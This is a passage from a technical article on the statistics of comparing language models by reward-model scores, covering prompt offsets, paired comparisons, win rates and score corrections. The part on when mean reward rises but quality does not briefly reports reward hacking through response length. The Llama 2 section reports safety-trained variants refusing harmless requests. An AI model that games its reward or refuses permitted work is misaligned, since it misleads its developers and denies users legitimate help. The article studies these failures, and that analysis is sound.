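| M | (3.0 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 | (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 | 0.50 |
| N | (0.0 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.75 | (−2.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 0.25 | 0.50 |

Only the difference between A's and B's averages is the same under M and N. A's average is 67% higher than B's under M and three times as high under N, so a claim that training raised mean reward by some percentage is meaningless for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes a similar point about benchmarks, where a score usually has little meaning except in relation to other models' scores.

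The reward model must receive the same prompts for every language model being compared, including any earlier turns of a conversation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the earlier turns and kept only the user's last message, the score of the final response changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. In tests where each language model holds its own conversation with a simulated user, the conversations diverge after the first reply, so the models are no longer answering the same prompts.

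### Where offsets do not cancel

The most common problem is a change in the test set. Suppose a reward model gives the old version of a language model an average of 2 on chat prompts and 0 on mathematics prompts. The new version scores 0.3 higher on both, but the developer has also added more mathematics prompts to the test set, so the new version's overall average can still be lower.

| | Chat | Mathematics | Test mix (chat/mathematics) | Mean reward |
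|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0 | 0.0 | 80/20 | 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 1.6 |
| New model | 2.3 | 0.3 | 50/50 | 0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.3 |

The new model is better at both chat and mathematics, yet its mean reward is 0.3 lower. Better responses raised the mean by 0.3, but the share of chat prompts fell by 0.3, and because a chat prompt scores 2 points higher than a mathematics prompt, this lowered the mean by 0.6. The result would be just as misleading if the reward model had no offsets and the 2-point gap existed only because mathematics is harder. The developer can fix the comparison by applying the old weights to the new model's topic averages, which gives 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.9. This works as long as the prompts within each topic are still of the same kind.

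Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how often a mismatch like this changes a ranking. Five small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, answered all 356 single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2's validation set. For each reward model, the researchers ranked the language models by mean reward in this paired comparison. They then made unpaired comparisons by randomly assigning each language model one part of the data: the longer prompts, the shorter prompts, or one of two groups of topics. Over twenty such assignments, the ranking never changed for the most stable reward model and changed 12 times for the least stable. These mismatches were mild, since all the prompts came from one dataset without coding tasks. Comparing averages that two companies report on their own private prompts would be much riskier.

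Missing responses cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose models A and B write equally good responses to ten prompts, and both would earn 1 on eight of them and −3 on the other two, for an average of 0.2. B runs past its length limit on the two low-scoring prompts, and the developer leaves those two out of B's average. B's failures have now raised its average to 1.0, well above A's. Averaging only the eight prompts that both models answered restores the tie, though the developer should report the failures separately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski followed a similar rule in their selection tests, dropping the whole prompt if a Claude judge returned no usable rating for one response.

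Offsets also remain when a developer compares one model's averages on two topics. A model that averages 2 on chat and 0 on mathematics is not necessarily worse at mathematics. In an example from image generation, Dong and colleagues assessed Stable Diffusion with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 23.4 on the ten object names they planned to train on and 21.6 on a separate set of names. It may have drawn the second set less well, or CLIP may give those names lower scores even when the picture is right.

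A developer can still compare a new model's improvement across topics, because subtracting the old model's score from the new model's cancels each topic's offset. In the example above, the gain is 0.3 on both topics. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.3 means people would prefer the new response about 57% of the time, whatever the topic.

The share of responses above a fixed score is more sensitive to offsets, which can change it even when both models answer the same prompts. In this example, the cutoff is 1, and the second reward model's scores are 0.5 lower on the first prompt and 0.5 higher on the second.

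| | First reward model, A | First reward model, B | Second reward model, A | Second reward model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Mean reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share above 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The two reward models predict the same preferences and give the two language models the same mean score, but a different language model passes more often under each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a fixed cutoff can transfer poorly between datasets. They set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six main reward models it kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Part of this increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because different language models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses.

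Checking a fixed score against labelled responses can give it some meaning. Meta treated a safety score below 0.15 as a sign of an unsafe response when it trained Llama 2. On its labelled test set, 89% of the responses below that score were unsafe, and the cutoff caught 55% of all unsafe responses. Those percentages apply to prompts like those in the test set, so a developer would need new labels for a different kind of prompt.

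### Error bars and paired differences

If two models answer separate random samples from one pool of prompts, the offsets favour neither model on average. They still add noise, because one sample may happen to contain more high-offset prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to one student sitting this year's exam and another sitting last year's, which may have been easier. A reward model may also score some prompts more generously than others, regardless of their difficulty.

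Let r_A and r_B be the scores of the two models on a random prompt. For separate samples of n prompts each, the variance of the difference between the averages is

(Var(r_A) + Var(r_B)) / n

and for a shared sample it is

(Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)) / n

The covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Offsets add Var(b) to each of the three terms, so they add 2 Var(b) to the first formula and nothing to the second. Real differences in difficulty also mostly cancel in the second formula when the same prompts are hard for both models.

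Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the rest of each model's score has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently, and the test has 400 prompts. The standard errors are then

unpaired: √((5 + 5) / 400) ≈ 0.16

paired: √((1 + 1) / 400) ≈ 0.07

If model A leads by 0.2, the 95% interval is 0.2 ± 0.31 without pairing and 0.2 ± 0.14 with it, so the lead is statistically significant only with pairing. An unpaired test would need 2,000 prompts per model to be as precise.

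A developer who runs both models on the same prompts can easily lose this advantage by publishing only each model's average and error bar. Readers then have to compare the models with the unpaired formula. Miller therefore recommends publishing the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlation between the models' scores.

Pairing probably helps less on real data than in the example, but it is still useful. HelpSteer2's responses come from several language models, so the intraclass correlation of their scores gives a rough idea of how much pairing helps. This correlation was 0.34 to 0.64 for the main reward models. Pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so it would shrink the error bars by about 19% to 40%. For the human ratings that reward models are meant to predict, the correlation on those prompts was about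 zero, so pairing would make almost no difference.

Sampling several responses per prompt helps too, but only if the developer averages them within each prompt before calculating the error. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and four responses per prompt, treating all the responses as independent understates the standard error of a model's average by a factor of about 1.6. Wang estimates the smallest difference between typical models that can be detected on HumanEval, which measures correctness on 164 coding problems. It is about 11 percentage points with an unpaired comparison, about 8 with a paired one, and 2 to 4 with a paired one that uses several answers per problem.

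Training reward curves are usually unpaired, since each step draws new prompts. If prompt offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the average offset of a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across steps with 64 prompts per batch, and about 0.04 with 2,048. Large random batches make this noise negligible. They do not help if a curriculum changes the kind of prompt during training, because the curve will then rise or fall with the mix. Scoring saved versions of the model on one fixed set of prompts avoids both problems.

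### Mean reward and win rate

Another way to compare two models is to count how often each gives the higher-scoring response. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the win rate as the chance that one model's response scores higher than the other's, plus half the chance of a tie. The win rate depends only on comparisons within a prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it. Win rate and mean reward can still rank two models differently, even when both models answer the same prompts.

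| Prompt | A's lead over B | Winner | Predicted chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | A | 55% |
| 2 | +0.2 | A | 55% |
| 3 | −1.0 | B | 27% |
| Overall | −0.2 on average | A wins 67% | 46% |

A wins two prompts out of three, but B has the higher mean reward because its one win is large. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn each gap into a probability that A is preferred. These probabilities also favor B on average, because A's two narrow wins give it probabilities only slightly above 50%. If A lost the third prompt by 5 instead of 1, its average deficit would grow from 0.2 to 1.5, while the predicted preference for A would fall only from 46% to 37% and its win rate would stay at 67%. A few extreme scores can therefore decide a comparison of mean rewards.

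Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the better measure in most cases where rewards do not simply mark a response right or wrong. Developers train reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward, which makes expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". They also show that a reward model can order almost every pair of responses correctly and still lead to a poor choice in terms of expected reward, because it may be wrong on a rare pair whose rewards differ greatly. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, expected reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor.

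Their argument about the scale of the scores is convincing, but the gaps between scores still carry information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap means that people agree more about which response is better, and the win rate ignores this. That can be dangerous where rare failures matter. A model that gives slightly smoother answers to 99 questions and dangerous advice on one has an excellent win rate. Developers can report both mean reward and win rate without extra scoring, because both use the same scores. If the two measures disagree, developers should check the prompts with the largest gaps.

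*InfAlign* (2024) uses a reward model but reports win rate as its main measure. A larger model scores responses from the trained and untrained versions of a language model in a paired comparison, and the paper reports how often the trained version scores higher. Dong and colleagues reported both mean reward and paired comparisons for RAFT, so the two can be compared. They measured mean reward on 4,608 prompts, then had GPT-4 and human experts judge responses to 100 of them.

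| RAFT with K = 32, compared with | Lead in mean reward | GPT-4: won–lost | People: won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, strong penalty for drifting | 0.22 | 65–32 | 66–14 |
| PPO, weaker penalty | 0.13 | 69–28 | 44–32 |
| RAFT with K = 8 | 0.15 | 48–37 | 40–24 |

All three measures favoured the same model in every comparison, but the size of the lead in mean reward poorly predicted how strongly GPT-4 preferred that model. GPT-4's preference was strongest where the lead was smallest. Human preferences matched the size of the lead more closely. With only 100 prompts, some of these differences are noise.

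Averaging can also make a mediocre reward model look good. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models against Chatbot Arena votes on responses by 20 language models. On hard prompts, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model picked the response that people preferred in only 56.6% of pairs. But when the researchers combined its judgements for each language model, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes. Its errors on single responses must have mostly averaged out.

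A reward model that ranks language models accurately may still be a poor choice for training them. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to select DPO data for copies of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 votes on the results. How well a reward model ranked language models had almost no correlation with the quality of the copy trained with it. The copy trained with the Skywork model scored 1,173, no better than the original model's 1,178. InternLM2-7B ranked models less accurately (0.76) but picked the preferred response more often (62.1%), and the copy trained with it scored 1,204. A developer might therefore sensibly use one reward model for training and another for measuring progress.

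### Ranks within each prompt in RewardBench 2

Averages from two reward models are not comparable, even on the same responses, because the models can score on different scales. One model's scores might run from −20 to 20 and another's from 0 to 1. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *REWARDBENCH 2* when they tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. In that test, many reward models scored answers from eight language models, each of which had answered 977 prompts.

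Malik and colleagues replaced each reward model's eight scores for a prompt with ranks from first to eighth, then averaged each language model's ranks over all the prompts. Their stated reason is that score ranges differ between reward models. Ranking also removes prompt offsets, though they do not give this as a reason. They use the ranks only for this analysis. The benchmark's main score is mostly the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the one correct response above three wrong ones. Prompt offsets cannot affect that share either.

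Average rank is closely related to win rate. If w is the average share of the other seven models that a language model beats on a prompt, and there are no ties, then

average rank = 1 + 7 × (1 − w)

Among eight models, one that beats the others 60% of the time has an average rank of 3.8. Ranks therefore have the same weakness as win rates, since an eighth-place answer counts the same whether it was hopeless or narrowly missed seventh. Ranks also depend on which models are compared. Adding a ninth model that often places between two others can change the gap between their average ranks, or even reverse their order, without changing any scores.

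The analysis found that reward models slightly favour their own base model's responses. This bias remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. A chat model built from the same base as the reward model should therefore have a small advantage in mean reward over a competitor's model, even on the same prompts.

### How developers have used mean reward

Early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback used mean reward to save time and money. During five rounds of training for Llama 2, Meta first compared variants by how much they improved the scores from its latest reward models, and later had people evaluate the major versions. Variants from the same round can be compared this way if they answer the same prompts. Comparing averages across rounds requires rescoring the responses with one reward model, because Meta kept retraining the reward models,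 which changes the offsets and scale of the scores.

In one paired comparison, Meta trained six Llama 2 variants with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and scored them on the same two sets of test prompts. *Llama 2* calls the averages "proxies of model performance". The mean safety score rose markedly with more safety data, while the mean helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta also plotted the whole distribution of safety scores, which showed that the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared. An average alone could not have shown whether the gain came from fixing the worst responses or from improving acceptable ones.

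The average helpfulness score stayed steady even though variants trained with more safety data refused more harmless requests. These refusals were very rare on the helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Mean reward measures performance only on the prompts in the test set, even if the developer pairs them carefully.

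Two other Llama 2 curves show the highest and the median score among up to 100 responses to each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The distance between the curves estimates how much the model could gain from rejection sampling. Both curves use the same prompts, so offsets do not affect this distance.

Meta also tested whether the score of a single response can be used as a measure, even though the reward models were trained only on pairs. Three annotators rated responses to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale. The reward models' scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall, which Meta took as support for using single scores. This is good evidence that offsets did not dominate the scores on those prompts, though a topic with few prompts could still have a large offset without changing the overall pattern.

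Dong and colleagues evaluated RAFT in 2023 mainly by mean reward and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. All the models answered the same 4,608 prompts, so the comparison was paired. The language model's mean reward was 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.08 after PPO and 2.29 after RAFT. The responses to the same prompts that people had preferred in the original dataset averaged 1.87, so prompt offsets cannot explain why the PPO and RAFT models scored higher. These models may have written better responses than the dataset's, or learned to produce what this reward model scores highly.

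For images, the same paper reports average scores from a model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. RAFT raised Stable Diffusion's average on the ten object names used in training from 4.63 to 6.14. This comparison was also paired, because both versions generated images of the same ten objects. The aesthetic model takes only the image as input, so its scores have no prompt offset in the strict sense. Some subjects may still make more attractive pictures than others, and a comparison between different sets of objects would include that difference.

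In their 2025 work on RIP, Yu and colleagues used mean reward to decide when to stop training in their HelpSteer2 runs. They saved several checkpoints, had each one answer the HelpSteer2 validation prompts, and kept the one with the highest average ArmoRM score. Offsets could not affect the choice because every checkpoint was scored on the same prompts by the same reward model. The winning average is probably a little too high, since the highest of several noisy averages is likely to have been raised by noise. This is harmless as long as the final results come from other tests, as they did here.

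### When mean reward rises but quality does not

Cancelling the offsets leaves the reward model's other errors in place. With each score split into quality q, offset b and error e as before, the difference on shared prompts is

R̄_A − R̄_B = average of (q_A − q_B) + average of (e_A − e_B)

Reward hacking, which Shen and colleagues found at ByteDance, can raise the second term while the first falls. Length is a common cause. RAFT's responses were about 22% longer than PPO's on average, which may account for some of RAFT's lead. Some model rankings calibrate for length for this reason.

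A rising average can also hide a decline in one skill. Llama 2's third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, despite steady improvement overall. Meta noticed this by reading the output, then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

The usual safeguard is to also evaluate the model with a judge that was not used in training. Meta added a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that its own measure was diverging from human preferences. It also compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, using both its own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. Llama 2's advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Both judges compared responses to the same prompt, so offsets between prompts cannot explain the difference. Meta's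 reward models were probably biased towards Llama 2 because they had been used to train it.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) includes a check of this kind. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 test prompts, and the new method won or tied in 67% to 70% of cases on average against each of three alternatives. The paper concludes that reward hacking did not drive its improvements. However, two identical methods that tied on 30% of the prompts would each have a win-or-tie rate of 65%, so without the number of ties these figures are only weak evidence that the new method is better.

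## Ways to correct scores before comparing prompts

Developers can correct a reward model's scores without retraining it, usually by subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, the score of a reference response, the average for its topic, or the part predictable from the response's length. They can't observe the prompt offset separately from the rest of the score, so every correction leaves part of the offset in place or removes something useful along with it.

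### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three responses to each of four prompts and wants to keep the best four of the twelve. The scores below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are the response lengths in words. The last column gives the score of one reference response from a weaker language model.

| Prompt | Topic | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
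| "What is 17 × 24?" | Technical | 3.2 (30) | 3.1 (20) | 3.0 (10) | 3.0 |
| "Fix this code", with no code attached | Technical | −1.0 (70) | −2.2 (50) | −2.8 (30) | −1.5 |
| "Write a short poem about rain" | Writing | 2.0 (120) | 1.0 (90) | 0.0 (60) | −0.5 |
| "Write a job application letter" | Writing | 3.0 (320) | 2.4 (260) | 0.0 (140) | 1.5 |

All three arithmetic answers are correct, and no language model could answer the code request well. The next table lists the original scores of the four responses that each method keeps.

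| Correction | Arithmetic | Code | Poem | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Subtract one constant from every score | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Subtract the prompt's average | – | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0, 2.4 |
| Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation | 3.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Subtract the reference score | – | – | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 2.4 |
| Standardise within each topic | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | – | – | 3.0 |
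| Keep two from each topic | 3.2, 3.1 | – | – | 3.0, 2.4 |
| Remove the trend with length | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 | – | 2.0 | – |

Subtracting one constant, such as the overall average, changes no comparison, and neither does dividing every score by the same positive number. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) does both, using each reward model's lowest and highest scores on the whole dataset:

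r′ = (r − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 puts reward models with different ranges on the same scale. It doesn't remove prompt offsets, because a response that scored higher than another before rescaling still scores higher afterwards, even if they answer different prompts.

### Subtracting the prompt's average

The simplest correction that treats prompts differently is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − r̄(x)

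where r̄(x) is the average score of K responses to prompt x. It removes the whole offset and keeps the order of responses to the same prompt. It also removes the average quality of the responses, and with it any sign that the prompt is hard or defective. In the example, the best reply to the broken code request is 1.0 above its prompt's average, exactly like the best poem, so the developer keeps both. Every prompt now has an average of zero, so the corrected averages are useless for choosing prompts.

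The average also has a sampling error. If the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is

s / √K

With s = 1, this error is 0.5 for four responses and 0.25 for sixteen. It is the same for every response to the prompt, so it acts as a new, random offset. Suppose the developer estimates the average from four separate responses and the original offsets have a standard deviation of only 0.3. The correction replaces those offsets with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes comparisons between prompts noisier. It also removes real differences in quality.

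Leaving a response's score out of the average it is compared with makes little difference. The score's distance from the average of the other K − 1 scores is always K / (K − 1) times its distance from the average of all K, so if every prompt has the same K, the developer keeps the same responses either way.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this correction on HelpSteer. They estimated each prompt's average score from twelve separate responses by two small language models, subtracted it from the scores of the rated responses, and kept the top 30%. When they selected responses by the original scores of six reward models, the average helpfulness rating was 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the prompt averages lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.33. For two Claude models used as judges, the ratings fell by 0.10 and 0.22.

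The loss follows from which responses change places:

change in average rating = share replaced × (average rating of newcomers − average rating of those removed)

For the worst-affected reward model, the correction replaced half of the selected responses, shifting the selection from prompts with good responses to prompts with worse ones. The added responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, so the selection's average rating fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33.

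Subtracting only part of the average might seem a sensible compromise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − w × r̄(x)

and chose the weight w on one half of the prompts. The best weight was zero for every reward model, apart from one half of the data for one of them. They also fitted a formula that predicts the human rating from both parts of the score:

predicted rating = a + b_1 × (r − r̄) + b_2 × r̄

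The original scores correspond to b_1 = b_2, and full subtraction corresponds to b_2 = 0. On new prompts, the fitted version changed the average rating by −0.011 to +0.018, so it was no better than using the original scores.

These results are strong evidence against subtracting prompt averages by default when the aim is to keep highly rated responses, but they don't show that the original scores are good for comparing prompts. Choosing the best number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's ranking within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. This is an upper limit because the choice uses the ratings themselves, including their errors. The results also concern the selected data rather than a model trained on it. In a preliminary fine-tuning comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference between the two selections.

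### Dividing by the prompt's standard deviation

Some prompts produce widely spread scores and others produce scores that are close together. To put them on one scale, a developer can also divide by the prompt's standard deviation:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) / s(x)

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the prompt's average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. Every prompt then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a developer can't use the corrected scores to choose prompts by their average or by how much their scores vary.

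The main drawback is that dividing by a small spread turns noise into large values. In the example, the best arithmetic answer scores 0.1 above its prompt's average and the best poem scores 1.0 above its own, but both get a z-score of 1.0. The arithmetic answers are equally correct, so the 0.1 difference is noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses to a prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

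Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't solve this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies language models that make recommendations, considers eight responses of which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. After subtracting the prompt's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, the higher one gets 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference is. The values would be the same if one answer were correct and seven were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead keeps small differences small, but gives prompts with widely spread scores more influence on training.

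When scores are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division also changes what training aims for. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with many responses per prompt, GRPO weights a small improvement in the pass rate p by

1 / √(p(1 − p))

An extra percentage point therefore counts about 3.6 times as much at a pass rate of 2% as at 50%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gives a point at either pass rate the same weight.

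Dividing by the standard deviation makes more sense when combining several reward models' scores on one prompt. *DARC* (2026) standardises each reward model's scores within the prompt before combining them, so that a model with a wide range doesn't dominate. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so losing the differences between prompts does no harm. However, the developer has to score every candidate before correcting any of the scores.

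### Standardising within a software task

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the same correction to AI agents that fix software bugs. Automated tests give each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a language model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. To rank the failures, the model compares pairs of its own failed attempts at a task, picks the more promising one and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each attempt.

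The scores come only from comparisons within a task, so they have no common scale across tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore standardise them within each group of attempts that share a task and a test result. In the main version, standardised scores between −0.5 and 0.5 become zero. The method compresses, recentres and rescales the rest into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, and every passing attempt still earns more than every failing one.

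The zone around zero is meant to suppress small differences, but it doesn't work when all the differences on a task are small. The squares of n standardised scores add up to n − 1, so the largest absolute z is always at least √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.71 for two attempts and more for larger groups. Two failed attempts will get almost exactly +0.15 and −0.15 whether the model scored them close together or far apart.

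The method as a whole still helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for 400 steps solved 34.7% of tasks, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for 270 steps improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce these gains, so the comparisons must have contained useful information. Losing the level of the scores does little harm here, because the tests already show which tasks the agent can solve.

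### Subtracting the score of a reference response

Instead of an average over the model's own responses, a developer can subtract the score of a fixed response to the same prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

The offset cancels, and a score of zero now means that the reward model rates the response and the reference equally. As with Pre-PPO's scores, the result depends on the quality of the reference. In the example, the weaker model also got the arithmetic right, so none of the arithmetic answers scores much higher than the reference. It wrote a bad poem, so even the second-best poem scores 1.5 higher than the reference.

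If the reference comes from a weaker model, the difference keeps some information that subtracting the prompt average would remove. The broken code request is not selected because neither model could answer it well. Hu and colleagues used a stronger model's response as the reference to find prompts on which their own model did worse.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) popularised this correction for filtering data. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the opening of a chat, with the user's message left blank, so the model wrote the message and then answered it. The reference for each prompt was a response from the Llama 3 base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. FsfairX scored both responses, and Xu and colleagues call the gap between their scores the reward difference.

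Two of their filters differ only in their reward condition. One requires a raw score above −12, and the other a reward difference above 0. Both also require a good, non-repetitive prompt that isn't very easy, and then keep the 300,000 longest responses. The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after training on each set, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length.

| Condition | AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, against Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard |
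|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score above −12 | 25.15 | 50.52 | 18.9 |
| Reward difference above 0 | 24.20 | 52.43 | 17.9 |

Neither condition is clearly better, but the comparison is a weak test of the correction. A cutoff of −12 is so low for FsfairX that it probably removes only broken responses, and choosing the longest responses may have made the two sets similar.

A single reference is noisy. Its score has a standard error of s, twice that of an average of four. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested how much this matters. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled k responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. During training with PPO, the reward was

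r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_j)

where the sum covers the k earlier responses. GPT-4 compared the results with ordinary PPO, and people judged the cases in which GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie. The table shows the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

| Task | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
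| Summarising Reddit posts | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |

On two of the three tasks, using one reference gave almost no benefit and using five gave a large one, as expected from the sampling error. The exact figures are uncertain because each task had about 100 prompts. An outside reward model also preferred the new method with k = 5, but the margin was smaller on dialogue, where the method won 54.4% of comparisons with PPO.

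It isn't clear why the method helps, though less noisy updates may be enough to explain the gain. In the basic theory of this kind of training, subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. The method also multiplies the corrected rewards by the running average of the original rewards divided by that of the corrected ones. This factor depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero level, since adding 10 to every original score would increase the factor and make the updates larger. A developer who copies the method should set the scale another way.

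The reference can also be the response to a different prompt, if both prompts ask for the same thing. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give equally good answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. They swap the demographic words in the response to the second prompt, then score both responses under the first prompt. The same offset then applies to both scores, whereas the difference between average scores under the two prompts would include the difference between the prompts' offsets.

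Demir and colleagues also explain that GRPO's standardisation isn't enough for this purpose, because it removes the offset but not differences in which kinds of response the reward model favours. For example, a reward model might score a warm tone higher when the user is a woman and a direct list higher when the user is a man. Scoring both responses under the same prompt works only when the original prompts are closely matched, so it can't be used to compare an arithmetic answer with a poem.

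### Normalising within topics and setting quotas

If offsets mainly differ between topics, the developer can standardise the scores within each topic t:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − m_t) / s_t

where m_t and s_t are the average and standard deviation of all scores in the topic. Shen and colleagues normalised scores within domains in this way for Pre-PPO. The alternative is a quota, which keeps a set number or share of the responses in each topic. CoT-Self-Instruct's rule of keeping the best of 32 similar instructions is a quota for very small groups.

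Both methods remove the part of the offset shared by a whole topic and keep differences between prompts within the topic, so the developer can still see that the code request is worse than the arithmetic question. An average over thousands of responses also has much less sampling error than an average over four, although rare topics may not have thousands of responses.

Offsets between prompts in the same topic remain, as they do within CoT-Self-Instruct's groups. The result also depends on how the developer divides prompts into topics. If arithmetic and coding had been separate topics, a quota of one response per topic would have kept a reply to the broken code request.

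Quotas force every topic to have the same pass rate, even if some topics have worse data. Suppose half of 100 coding responses are broken but only 5 of 100 chat responses are. Keeping the best 70 of each leaves at least 20 broken coding responses and throws away 25 good chat responses. Standardising has nearly the same effect when the topics' score distributions have similar shapes. When they don't, one topic can still dominate. In the arithmetic example, the low scores on the code request pull down the technical average, so all three arithmetic answers stay well above it and the selection doesn't change.

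Corrected scores can't show whether one topic's data is worse than another's. A developer has to learn that from human ratings, tests or reading a sample, and can then give the topic with worse data a smaller quota.

### Removing a trend with length

Many reward models favour long responses. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each character or word:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α × length of y

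A suitable α depends on the reward model's scale, so a penalty that works for one model may do nothing for another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2025) estimate the trend from the scores themselves. They assume that a score is the sum of the response's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length, and propose two ways to estimate that bias.

The local average for a response is the mean score of all responses whose length is within a distance d of its own. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average length gap between paired responses. Subtracting the local average from the response's score gives the corrected score. The estimate can be noisy because some lengths have few examples.

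Locally weighted regression estimates how response length biases reward scores. For each response, the method takes a fixed fraction of the dataset closest to it in length, gives the nearest responses the most weight, and fits a straight line to their scores as a function of length. The line's value at the response's length is the estimated bias. The method then repeats the fit, giving less weight to responses far from the trend, so that a few extreme scores don't distort it. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

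Both estimates assume that true quality does not vary with length, on average. If longer responses really are better, the correction removes that difference too. The assumption fails on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that removing 1.4 times the estimated trend gave the largest gain on that benchmark. A developer can also remove less than the full trend, for example when prompts ask for detailed answers.

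On RewardBench, one of the paper's three test settings, the local average raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.29 points on average, and locally weighted regression raised it by 2.93. A fixed length penalty alone raised it by 2.18, and applying that penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11 in total, which is the paper's main figure. A few models got slightly worse, by about one point at most with regression.

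In the second setting, eight reward models that strongly favor longer responses ranked 184 language models by their responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. Regression brought all eight rankings closer to AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted ranking. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human votes from August 2024 rose for six reward models and fell for two. The rankings also became harder to manipulate by telling a language model to write more or less.

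Finally, Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Language model and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
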